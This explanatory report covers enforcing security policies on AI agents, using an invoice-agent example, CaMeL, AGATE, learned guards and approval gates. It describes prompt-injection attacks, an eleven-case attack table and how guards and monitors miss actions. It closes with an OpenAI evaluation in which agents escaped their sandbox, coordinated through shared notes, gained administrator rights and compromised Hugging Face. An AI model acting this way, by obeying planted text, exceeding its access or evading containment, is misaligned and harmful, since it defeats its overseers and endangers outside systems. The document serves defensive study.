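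A rule against leaks fails the first condition. An email reveals a competitor's price if the agent would have written something different had the price been different, and a single run cannot show that. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outgoing email after a price lookup, which would prevent the leak but also block many harmless emails.

### Two states for the invoice agent

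Schneider describes such monitors as automata, which have a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and needs only two states. A similar automaton for the invoice agent could have the states "clean" and "has read untrusted text":

- The agent starts each session clean, and may then make any tool call that the firm's other rules permit.
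- When it opens a supplier's email, it moves to "has read untrusted text".
- In that state it may still read the ledger and draft replies, but the monitor refuses any request to send an email or prepare a payment.
- No step leads back to "clean".

A planted instruction could not lead to a payment in the same session, but neither could a genuine invoice, because the agent starts almost every task by opening a supplier's email. The firm could let someone in finance approve individual actions in the second state, but with 1,000 invoices a month, that person would soon start approving them without reading them.

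A different set of states would suit the firm better. The monitor could record which supplier's ledger entries the agent has opened, then block it from opening another supplier's entries or emailing anyone but that supplier until a new session starts. The agent could then discuss a supplier's own prices with that supplier and would have no competitor's prices to reveal. However, the agent could no longer compare suppliers. The firm would also have to keep the agent's memory separate for each supplier, or notes from one session could carry prices into the next.

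Either automaton works only if the monitor recognises every way the agent can read data or send a message. Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, the invoice agent can send a message by writing it in the reference line of a payment.

### Labels that follow the data

Keeping a single state for a whole session is crude, because one supplier's email makes everything afterwards suspect. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses confidentiality labels, which record who may see the data, and integrity labels, which record what sources influenced it.

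| Data | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's email | Supplier A | Finance, supplier A |
| Ledger entry with supplier B's prices | The firm | Finance, supplier B |
| Summary of both | Supplier A, the firm | Finance |

The summary inherits every source of its inputs, but only the readers that both inputs allow. In symbols, for a value *z* made from *x* and *y*:

- sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)
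- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A gateway that checks these labels would refuse to email the summary to supplier A, who is not among its readers. It would also refuse to take a new account number from the summary, because supplier A may have influenced it.

In ordinary software, an interpreter can track that a total depends only on a price and a quantity. With a language model, any part of the prompt may have influenced any word of the output, so the safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything in the prompt. If the prompt included supplier B's prices, even "Thank you, we have received your invoice" is labelled as readable only by finance. After a few steps, nearly everything is labelled both secret and untrusted, and the policy blocks most of the agent's work.

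Systems therefore need controlled exceptions. Declassification lets more people read a piece of data, as when finance decides that supplier A may see its payment date. Endorsement raises the trust in a piece of data, as when software matches an account number from an email to an entry on the approved list and then treats the number as trusted. The model must not be able to make these exceptions, because a planted instruction could trigger them and the labels would then be only a stated control.

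Labels also miss some leaks. Suppose the agent accepts supplier A's offer if supplier B charges more, and declines it otherwise. The reply contains no price, but it tells A whether B charges more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, an earlier label-based system, does not cover this kind of leak. A system that tracks it has to restrict even more of the agent's output.

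### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a proposal Willison made in 2023 to split the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the mechanism in detail. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay supplier A's latest invoice if it matches the ledger:

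1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the amount and the account number.
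4. The interpreter stores the results as variables, with labels for their sources and permitted readers.
5. When the program reaches the payment, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that emails the ledger to a stranger, because the model that writes the steps never reads the invoice. It can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, so the firm also needs a policy at step 5. The instruction may also influence which planned branch the program takes. For example, a false total could make the program skip a payment that was due.

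### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They measured attacks on an adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model in each setup. The task-completion figures in the table come from AssetOpsBench, with 112 tasks. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL for systems of several agents.

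| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Fewer tasks completed than without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points |

These are averages over very different models. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 36.1% to 0.5%. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. Task completion fell by about 13 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which is less than the average. A firm that uses GPT-5.5 would therefore complete considerably fewer tasks with CaMeL, and this benchmark cannot show that it needs the protection.

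The argument for accepting that trade-off is that the benchmark's attacks don't adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model tested. New wording may persuade a model that reads it, but it can't add steps to a plan that another model wrote without seeing that wording. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so independent replication would be useful.

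All these runs left out the policies at step 5, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues switched the policies on for 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 22 tasks the plan did not do what the user wanted, with or without the team's extension to CaMeL, though a stronger model would probably have planned some of those better. But both versions also blocked 17 of the harmless tasks.

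Planning is hard for the privileged model because it has to write code for data it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the agents performed reasonably. Long tasks make planning harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the method to agents that operate a computer, the average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. When a plan has more branches, planted text can also steer the agent towards a wider range of actions.

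*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a system that relaxes the strict division of labour. An agent that has read untrusted text can keep using tools, but labels restrict which calls it can make. For example, the invoice agent could look up another ledger entry after reading an email, even if it hadn't planned the lookup.

### Several agents, and plans checked in advance

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and a planted instruction still caused it to send private data to an outsider. The attack worked because the system treated requests from other agents as no less trustworthy than requests from the user. The researchers also proved that the guarantee does not carry over to any hierarchy of two or more agents that has an untrusted tool and lets agents pass on tool results in their requests.

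Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Every attack that had got past ordinary CaMeL relied on such an instruction, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. With 949 attempts per model, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

The whole plan exists before the first tool call, so CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can turn it into a set of states. A program called a model checker then examines every possible path through those states, which lets it test rules about what must happen. One rule in their tests requires an agent in a security team to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. If any path leaves a ticket open, the model checker rejects the plan, and the privileged model gets a description of that path so that it can repair the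 plan.

This doesn't contradict Schneider, who excluded methods that analyse a program before it runs. The check establishes that the plan includes closing the ticket, but it doesn't guarantee that the ticket will be closed, because the ticket system could crash before that step.

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the team constructed, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result was nearly inevitable because the team chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. More informatively, CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a file, so CaMeL still has to check each call. When CaMeLoT can't determine whether data will be trustworthy, it treats the data as untrustworthy and may reject a safe plan.

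### AGATE

CaMeL requires a firm to build its agent around a fixed plan. AGATE (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) instead adds checks to an existing harness. It checks who authorised each action and where the data in the action came from. No language model takes part in these decisions. AGATE has adapters for DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw.

AGATE accepts authorisation only from the operator's settings and from approvals that the harness reports. A claim of approval in an email or in memory has no effect. An approval covers one session and the exact arguments of the call, and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If finance approved a payment of 1,200 euros to one account, the agent could not use that approval for a different account or sum.

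AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text the agent reads, together with their source. When a tool call would send something across a protected boundary, such as an email to an outsider, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints. If they match and the policy forbids sending data from that source to that destination, AGATE blocks the call. It would detect a competitor's price list pasted into an email, but would miss a paraphrase such as "they charge about a tenth less than you".

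Several parts of the evaluation do not measure protection. Many of the 153 attack records show what agents do without AGATE. Agents carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs that disguised it as routine work, and in 12 of 46 runs where it was easier to recognise, although the tasks also differed. A separate set of 252 monitored runs covered 63 scenarios on two harnesses.

Twelve of those scenarios involved business tools, for tasks such as refunds and messages. In the monitored runs, the agent made the call that each scenario was designed to detect in all twelve on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block them. Blocking may not explain this difference, because an instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's input reached OpenCode but never reached DeepSeek Harness in those runs.

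In later tests on DeepSeek Harness, AGATE's refusals depended on which tools the operator had permitted. In one scenario, similar to the false note in the invoice agent's memory, a planted file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the refund for lack of authorisation when the operator had listed no permitted tools, but when the operator had permitted the refund tool in general, the agent no longer needed an approval and only the data check remained. Across the twelve scenarios, AGATE refused 11 requests for lack of authorisation with an empty list and 5 with a list of 22 tools. These counts don't measure how many attacks it prevented.

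In another scenario, AGATE first blocked a request to delete emails permanently, but a later version of the request reached the simulated tool. The check depended on text from an untrusted source staying recognisable. Zhang and colleagues designed a step that decodes disguised text before comparing it, but their tests don't show that it was active, and decoding would not catch a paraphrase.

AGATE also interferes with legitimate work. It made eight refusals across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result or how much the checks slow an agent down.

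An invoice agent routinely reuses text, since a normal reply to a supplier repeats the invoice number, the amounts and often part of the original email. Before turning on blocking, the firm would have to declare that text from a supplier may go back to the same supplier, and then run a few weeks of old invoices through AGATE in recording mode to see what else it would have blocked.

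## Turning written policy into rules a machine can apply

Gateways, sandboxes and label-based systems such as AGATE can only apply a policy written in a form software can evaluate. The invoice firm's policy is three sentences in a system prompt. The rule about bank accounts converts almost word for word, the rule about ledger data needs a definition first, and the rule about fairness will always need judgement.

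### Sorting the rules

Baracaldo sorts policies on two scales: how precise the definition is, and how firmly the mechanism guarantees compliance. A list of forbidden words is precise, and ordinary software can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so an operator must rely on a trained model that will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo considers both pairings sound and calls them the deterministic and stochastic regions. In the "Pretty Please" region, the policy is precise and a hard mechanism exists, but the operator merely asks the model to comply. The semi-stochastic region covers systems that split a complicated instruction into small steps, check each one and repeat it if necessary.

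| Rule | What the firm must define | Best available enforcement | Region if it exists only in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never pay a new bank account without approval | Who may approve an account | A list in the payment service | "Pretty Please" |
| 2. Never send ledger data outside the company | "Ledger data" and "outside" | Labels on ledger entries, with a learned guard for paraphrases | Stochastic until the firm defines the terms, then "Pretty Please" |
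| 3. Treat suppliers' complaints fairly | "Fairly", which no definition will settle | The written rule, a learned guard or a person | Stochastic |

If "ledger data" in rule 2 means every fact in the ledger, the agent can't tell a supplier when the firm will pay its invoice. If it means only account numbers, the agent can send a competitor's prices outside the firm. The firm might instead define it as "any value from a ledger entry that concerns someone other than the recipient", and state that the model's vendor doesn't count as "outside". It could then label the entries and have the mail gateway enforce the rule using those labels.

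The definition also changes the rule slightly. A remark that the firm is short of cash would violate the original sentence, but it might not contain a value from any entry. In addition to the labels, the firm would probably want a learned guard to catch such remarks. Baracaldo recommends a similar combination for private information, with exact pattern matching for social security numbers and looser matching for the rest.

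Even rule 3 has a part that software can enforce. If complaints arrive at a dedicated email address, the mail gateway can hold every reply from that address until a person releases it. That guarantees a review, though the reviewer may be no fairer than the agent.

### Making the written and formal rules agree

A correct translation of a written rule into a formal one permits exactly the same actions in every situation the deployment can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mutual entailment. A formal rule that is too permissive allows harmful actions, and one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. Nobody can test the condition directly, because the written rule is ambiguous. The paper divides the difficulty into three open research problems.

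Grounding means specifying what each word refers to in the system. For rule 1, "new" can mean "not on the supplier's list of approved accounts", which software can look up. "Sensitive" is harder because its meaning depends on the situation. A supplier's price is sensitive in an email to a competitor but not in one to that supplier.

Checking a machine rule means comparing it with the written policy. Any automatic comparison has to interpret the policy, so it can be wrong too. The answers researchers test systems against have the same problem. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) points out that evaluations usually compare a system's rules with one annotator's and accept only exact matches, although another careful reader might have understood the text differently.

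Synthesis means producing the formal rule. An ideal method would limit how far the rule can depart from the written policy, and would update the rule as the task develops. Most existing systems use a language model to translate the policy and have no such limit.

### A translation that passes review and is wrong

Suppose the invoice firm adds another rule: "Payments over 1,000 euros need the approval of two people." A model translates it like this:

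```
ALLOW prepare_payment(supplier, account, amount, approval)
    WHEN amount <= 1000
    OR   approval is not empty
```

A reviewer tries the first three payments in this table and finds nothing wrong.

| Payment | Written rule | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 900 euros, no approval | Allow | Allow |
| 1,500 euros, no approval | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1,500 euros, two people have approved | Allow | Allow |
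| 1,500 euros, one person has approved | Refuse | Allow |
| 1,500 euros, the agent filled in the field itself | Refuse | Allow |

The policy requires approval from two people, but the translated rule checks only that a field is not empty. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind in its "dual approval" benchmark category, and acknowledges that the check does not test for two independent approvers. A correct rule would look up the approvals in finance's own system and confirm that they came from two different people's logins.

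Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating a policy may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text, or misstate a condition. One of their checks, coverage, tests whether each written requirement has at least one formal rule. The two-person requirement has one, so it would pass despite the mistake in that rule. They also analyse the conditions under which a policy allows an action, and someone who compared the result with the original sentence could find the mistake.

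Other systems give the model less to write. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies*, the model only fills in a small fixed template, and a compiler that uses no model builds the policy. The method also includes back-translation, which turns a formal rule back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. If a rule came back as "Payments over 1,000 euros need an entry in the approval field", a reader at the invoice firm would probably be suspicious.

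*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) presents a method that breaks each policy into components, validates them, then compiles and tests the result. Compared with a single prompt, this reduced two dangerous errors: missing rules that deny access and incomplete conditions. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the original text, not writing the code.

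### Checks derived from instruction files

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated the translation for coding agents. ContextCov turns a project's instruction file into checks in four steps:

1. Extraction: a parser keeps each rule together with the headings above it, and a model rewrites the rule so that it makes sense alone. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
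2. Routing: a model assigns the rule to one of four groups, which are commands, source code, program structure that software can check, and design principles that need judgement.
3. Synthesis: a coding agent writes a Python check, tries it and revises it. For a design principle, it writes guidance for a model that will act as judge.
4. Enforcement: ContextCov blocks forbidden commands before they run and reports faults in the code to the agent. The judging model can only issue warnings.

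Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks predated instruction files for agents, so a model wrote the files from the projects' documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks from these files, 93 of which relied on the judging model.

Of the 781 generated Python checks, 780 passed a syntax test, but they were less reliable at identifying real violations. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and human annotators confirmed 82.8% of a random sample of 384. About one in six was therefore a false alarm, which fits the view that interpreting written rules is harder than generating valid code. The sample contained only flagged violations, so it doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed or how many written rules never got a check.

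| What the agent received | Final changes with no violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the prompt | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file and a second model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

ContextCov's compliance figures overstate its effect because they were measured with its own checks. An agent that gets up to five rounds of feedback from a set of checks should do better on those checks, and if a check encodes a rule incorrectly, following the incorrect version counts as compliance. The gain in bugs fixed is smaller but more convincing because it was measured with the benchmark's own tests.

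Sharma chose to read ambiguous rules strictly. "Use pnpm" names one program for installing JavaScript packages, so ContextCov blocks three rival programs everywhere, even if the maintainer meant the rule for a single folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct a wrong block, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. Strict reading is a good policy for payments to new accounts, but for rule 2 it could stop every reply to a supplier, and staff might switch the check off.

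Developers can read and edit the checks before they take effect, so they can see what check the model produced from a vague sentence. ContextCov assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the instruction file and that the project contains nothing hostile. Sharma presents it as protection against an agent's mistakes, not as a security sandbox.

### Training a guard on a firm's policies

A firm that has a written policy but no code to check compliance can give the text to a guard, a model trained to check an agent's actions. Shang and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs trained one to judge each tool call using the policy, the user's request and the information available before the call. They used 698 simulated scenarios with databases and tools, and policies from ten families, such as spending limits, prohibited hours and access to other people's records.

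Training ran for ten rounds. In each, an attacking model wrote requests, some intended to cause a violation, and an agent that had not seen the policy turned them into tool calls. The simulated environment ran every valid call, including those the guard would have blocked. A rule checker and a language model then judged whether each call broke the policy. The researchers trained the guard on a balanced mix of violations and permitted calls, including calls it had recently misjudged. They also added useful new attack strategies to an archive for later rounds.

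The final test used separate scenarios, some related to the training scenarios and some from groups the guard had not seen. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so the guard could not catch violations just by recognising banned tools. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the related scenarios and the second is for the unseen groups.

| Setup | Violations that got through | Harmless requests refused |
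|---|---|---|
| No policy | 98.50% / 99.34% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.77% / 13.16% | 8.79% / 9.21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard, without this training | 10.47% / 14.47% | 5.23% / 6.58% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.63% / 17.11% | 3.55% / 1.97% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.22% / 7.89% | 7.48% / 5.92% |

The trained guard let through 40% to 44% fewer violations than policy prompting and refused fewer harmless requests. However, it refused at least twice as many harmless requests as it had before training. In the related scenarios, its violation rate was 2.25 percentage points lower than that of an untrained Claude Haiku 4.5, but its rate of wrongful refusals was 2.25 points higher.

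An operator can let fewer violations through by also blocking the calls that the guard only marks as needing verification. In the tests, only about 3% of violations would then have got through, but the guard would have refused 12.5% of harmless requests in the related scenarios and 17.8% in the others. Even without blocking those calls, a guard that stopped invoices at the same rate as harmless test requests would stop 59 to 75 of the invoice firm's 1,000 invoices each month.

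The results provide little evidence about rules like "treat complaints fairly", because Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that their rule checker could decide. Software could therefore have enforced every policy in the test once somebody had written the check. They recommend using complete checks directly where they exist, but did not compare the guard with them. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and each violation could be recognised from a single call. In an outside benchmark of multi-agent systems, the guard let 18.75% of violations through. The benchmark had only 18 harmless runs, and the guard blocked something in 12 of them.

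The labels show that it can be hard to agree on what a policy means. The rule checker and the labelling model both reached a verdict on 3,036 released records, and they disagreed on 191. In 180 of those, the checker found a violation and the model didn't. Some of the disagreements remain unresolved.

### What a learned guard does and does not enforce

The harness enforces the guard's verdict, so a blocked call does not run, whatever the agent outputs. But the verdict comes from a model that can err, so a learned guard belongs between stated and enforced controls. The safeguards register should record the guard's measured error rates and what happens if it fails to answer. In Shang and colleagues' tests, a call went ahead if the software could not read the guard's response. For payments, the firm should block the call in that case.

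Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the guard that a bad action is fine, and withholding the results keeps any text planted in them from reaching the guard. A fast filter checks each action that reaches the guard, and the guard reasons at length only about the ones the filter flags.

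In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the guard blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Casual requests pose the same translation problem as written policies. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history.

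### What human approval enforces

An approval gate, such as the payment service's hold on a transfer, enforces only a pause, and that pause has to come before the action. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises oversight that starts only after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls, because the agent may already have done the harm by then.

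The person may not use the pause to think. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. In the company's experiment, paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

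The testers had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Willison nevertheless accepts that Anthropic's guard is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, even though it misses some dangerous commands.

Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts did not show what a command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that treats repeated approval as growing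 trust could widen an agent's permissions because its user was tired or rushed.

### Asking less often and more clearly

Fixed rules can settle most cases before anyone sees a prompt. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends four tiers, which the invoice firm could adapt as follows:

- Always refuse, whatever a user approves: the agent editing its own settings or the list of approved accounts.
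- Allow without asking: reading the mailbox and drafting replies.
- Allow under a specific rule: paying a listed account within the limit.
- Refuse everything else unless a person approves that particular case.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would cross its boundary. It also describes agents that ask for one approval of a whole plan. The high rejection rate for plans makes this design attractive, but the agent may have to depart from the plan later. *Options, Not Clicks* reuses an earlier approval as long as a new action stays within the same boundaries. NVIDIA rejects that approach for actions that breach a sandbox's isolation and wants a fresh approval each time.

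A clearer approval prompt can help too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs the command in a sandbox first and reports its effects to the approver. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a certain tool. Claude Code's guard allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that, but the tool also overwrote source code. The report showed the overwritten file, which was enough to justify blocking the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. Someone in finance would then see that a payment of 4,900 euros was the fourth to the same supplier that day.

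Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether letting users set standing rules in advance protects them better. The study had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, another had a model review them, and the third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

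The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Participants in this group saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the rules didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them up. The rules mostly postponed the decision, since 114 of the 140 were "ask". Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

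People who approved every action did slightly better than the automated reviewer, the reverse of Anthropic's result. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, about everyday matters such as spending and email, whereas Anthropic's testers saw long series of technical commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the results fit the idea that people judge better when prompts are few and easy to understand.

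A refusal also has to hold when the agent tries another approach. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. Claude Code's guard tells the agent not to work around a block, and returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A limit in the receiving system, such as the list of approved accounts, still applies whichever approach the agent tries.

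### Who may change the policy

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent may get a different task with every request. If the invoice firm wants its agent to handle refunds next month, somebody has to give it a new tool and new rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that only an authorised user, administrator or developer should be able to do this, and that outside content should not expand the agent's permissions. The firm may start offering refunds because of a supplier's email, but the agent still needs permission from one of those people to pay them.

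Letting a model write the policy for each task is convenient but weakens that protection. Baracaldo describes Conseca, in which a model generates a policy for the current context and ordinary software enforces it. The software may perfectly enforce a rule that the model got wrong. If the firm used such a system, the model should write the policy before it reads any supplier's email, and a person should approve any new permission.

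Tightening a policy is safer than loosening it. As long as the enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning, permitting fewer actions cannot allow anything the old policy excluded. The firm could therefore let one clerk lower the payment limit immediately but require two people to raise it. Lowering the limit to zero would still stop all payments, so the firm should log reductions as well as increases.

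NVIDIA recommends never letting an agent modify its own configuration files, even with a user's approval, and letting only a person edit them directly. It also recommends company-wide bans that individual users can't override. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a related protection in Claude Code, which starts a session with manual approval if the project's own settings request the mode that skips ordinary prompts. Otherwise, anyone who could change the project's files could loosen the controls for everyone who opened the project.

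Baracaldo recommends storing the policy separately from the application, so that finance can change a limit without a programmer rewriting the harness. The firm should generate the sentence in the system prompt from the same record, so that the stated limit matches the enforced one.

Policies can also conflict. One of Baracaldo's examples is a ban on sending email that clashes with a duty to alert someone's emergency contact. Hospitals handle some conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is not normally theirs. The invoice firm might need a similar rule if its electricity supplier changed banks and threatened to cut off the power while the clerks who approve accounts were away. It should decide beforehand who may make an exception, for how much money, and who will review it afterwards. Without that rule, someone in a hurry may give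 the agent a credential that bypasses the list and forget to revoke it.

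## How enforced controls fail, and how to test them

A bank credential that bypasses the list of approved accounts would leave the list itself in perfect order. The payment service would go on refusing unlisted accounts, and the fraudulent payment would take another route. Every enforced control rests on assumptions of this kind, and five are worth checking in any deployment:

- Every route to the action passes the check. The invoice firm's bank might also accept payment files that never go through the payment service.
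- The agent cannot alter the check. The gateway's rules might sit in a folder that the agent can write to.
- The agent's permissions are no wider than its task. The ledger credential might also open the payroll.
- The isolation that everyone describes actually exists. A test copy of the agent might still have a connection to the real bank.
- The person who approves an action understands it. A clerk might release a payment after reading only the agent's summary.

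### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks and records which security principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, because data or instructions went somewhere a sound policy would have blocked. The table lists the other principles violated. The paper uses "human weak link" for the principle that a design must account for people who approve, configure or program something wrongly.

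| Attack | What went wrong | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message from outside led the assistant to leak private data such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent made its files public through a tool meant for testing | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | The same agent sent secrets to an outsider | Least privilege |
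| Claude Code | A command that needed no approval could carry data out | Least privilege |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | A planted work ticket led a code editor to leak credentials | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run an attacker's commands | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Planted text misdirected an agent that uses a web browser | Human weak link |
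| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | Planted text entered the stored memories, and later conversations leaked | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A coding agent could change system settings and run any command | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the takeover of a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output took control of the user's command-line window | Complete mediation |

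Least privilege appears six times in the table, but the count is approximate because the paper's text adds least privilege to the ChatGPT memory case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor case. The selection is also narrow, since ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. The table therefore shows what can go wrong but is poor evidence of how often it does.

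Some cases fit more than one of the five assumptions. Anthropic required a person's approval for many commands that could send data from Claude Code to unknown addresses, but had mistakenly let one such command run without approval. The paper counts this as excess privilege, but it was equally a route that the approval check did not cover.

The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the tool concerned or let the agent run everything automatically. A register entry that read "user confirms each action" would have been wrong for that developer's machine, even though it correctly described the product.

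Permissions can be too wide even when the list of permitted tools is short. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, makes this point about the assistant that removed another gym customer from a waiting list. The assistant's permissions limited which interface it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a particular person, resource and condition, and narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another. The invoice agent should be able to correct ledger entries only for the supplier whose invoice it is handling.

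### The shared package service at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internally hosted package service with its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got the service to send requests on their behalf, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face.

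Several assumptions failed at Artifactory. OpenAI had restricted the agents' own connections, but not every route through the software they could reach. It had meant separate runs to stay isolated, but many of them shared a login to Artifactory, and agents left notes there for one another. In May they could do this without exploiting a software flaw, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside its summary. By late June agents had also gained administrator rights over the service, so they controlled part of the boundary meant to confine them.

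| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
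| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them with the break-in |

OpenAI had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. The people who saw it in May did not handle the outage in July, and the leaders responsible for the response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

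After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation, and found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The experiments are preliminary, and they changed the harness and the prompt together, so the effect of the written instructions alone is unknown. Even a hundredth of the original rate may be too high when agents can communicate, because one that finds a way out can tell all the others.

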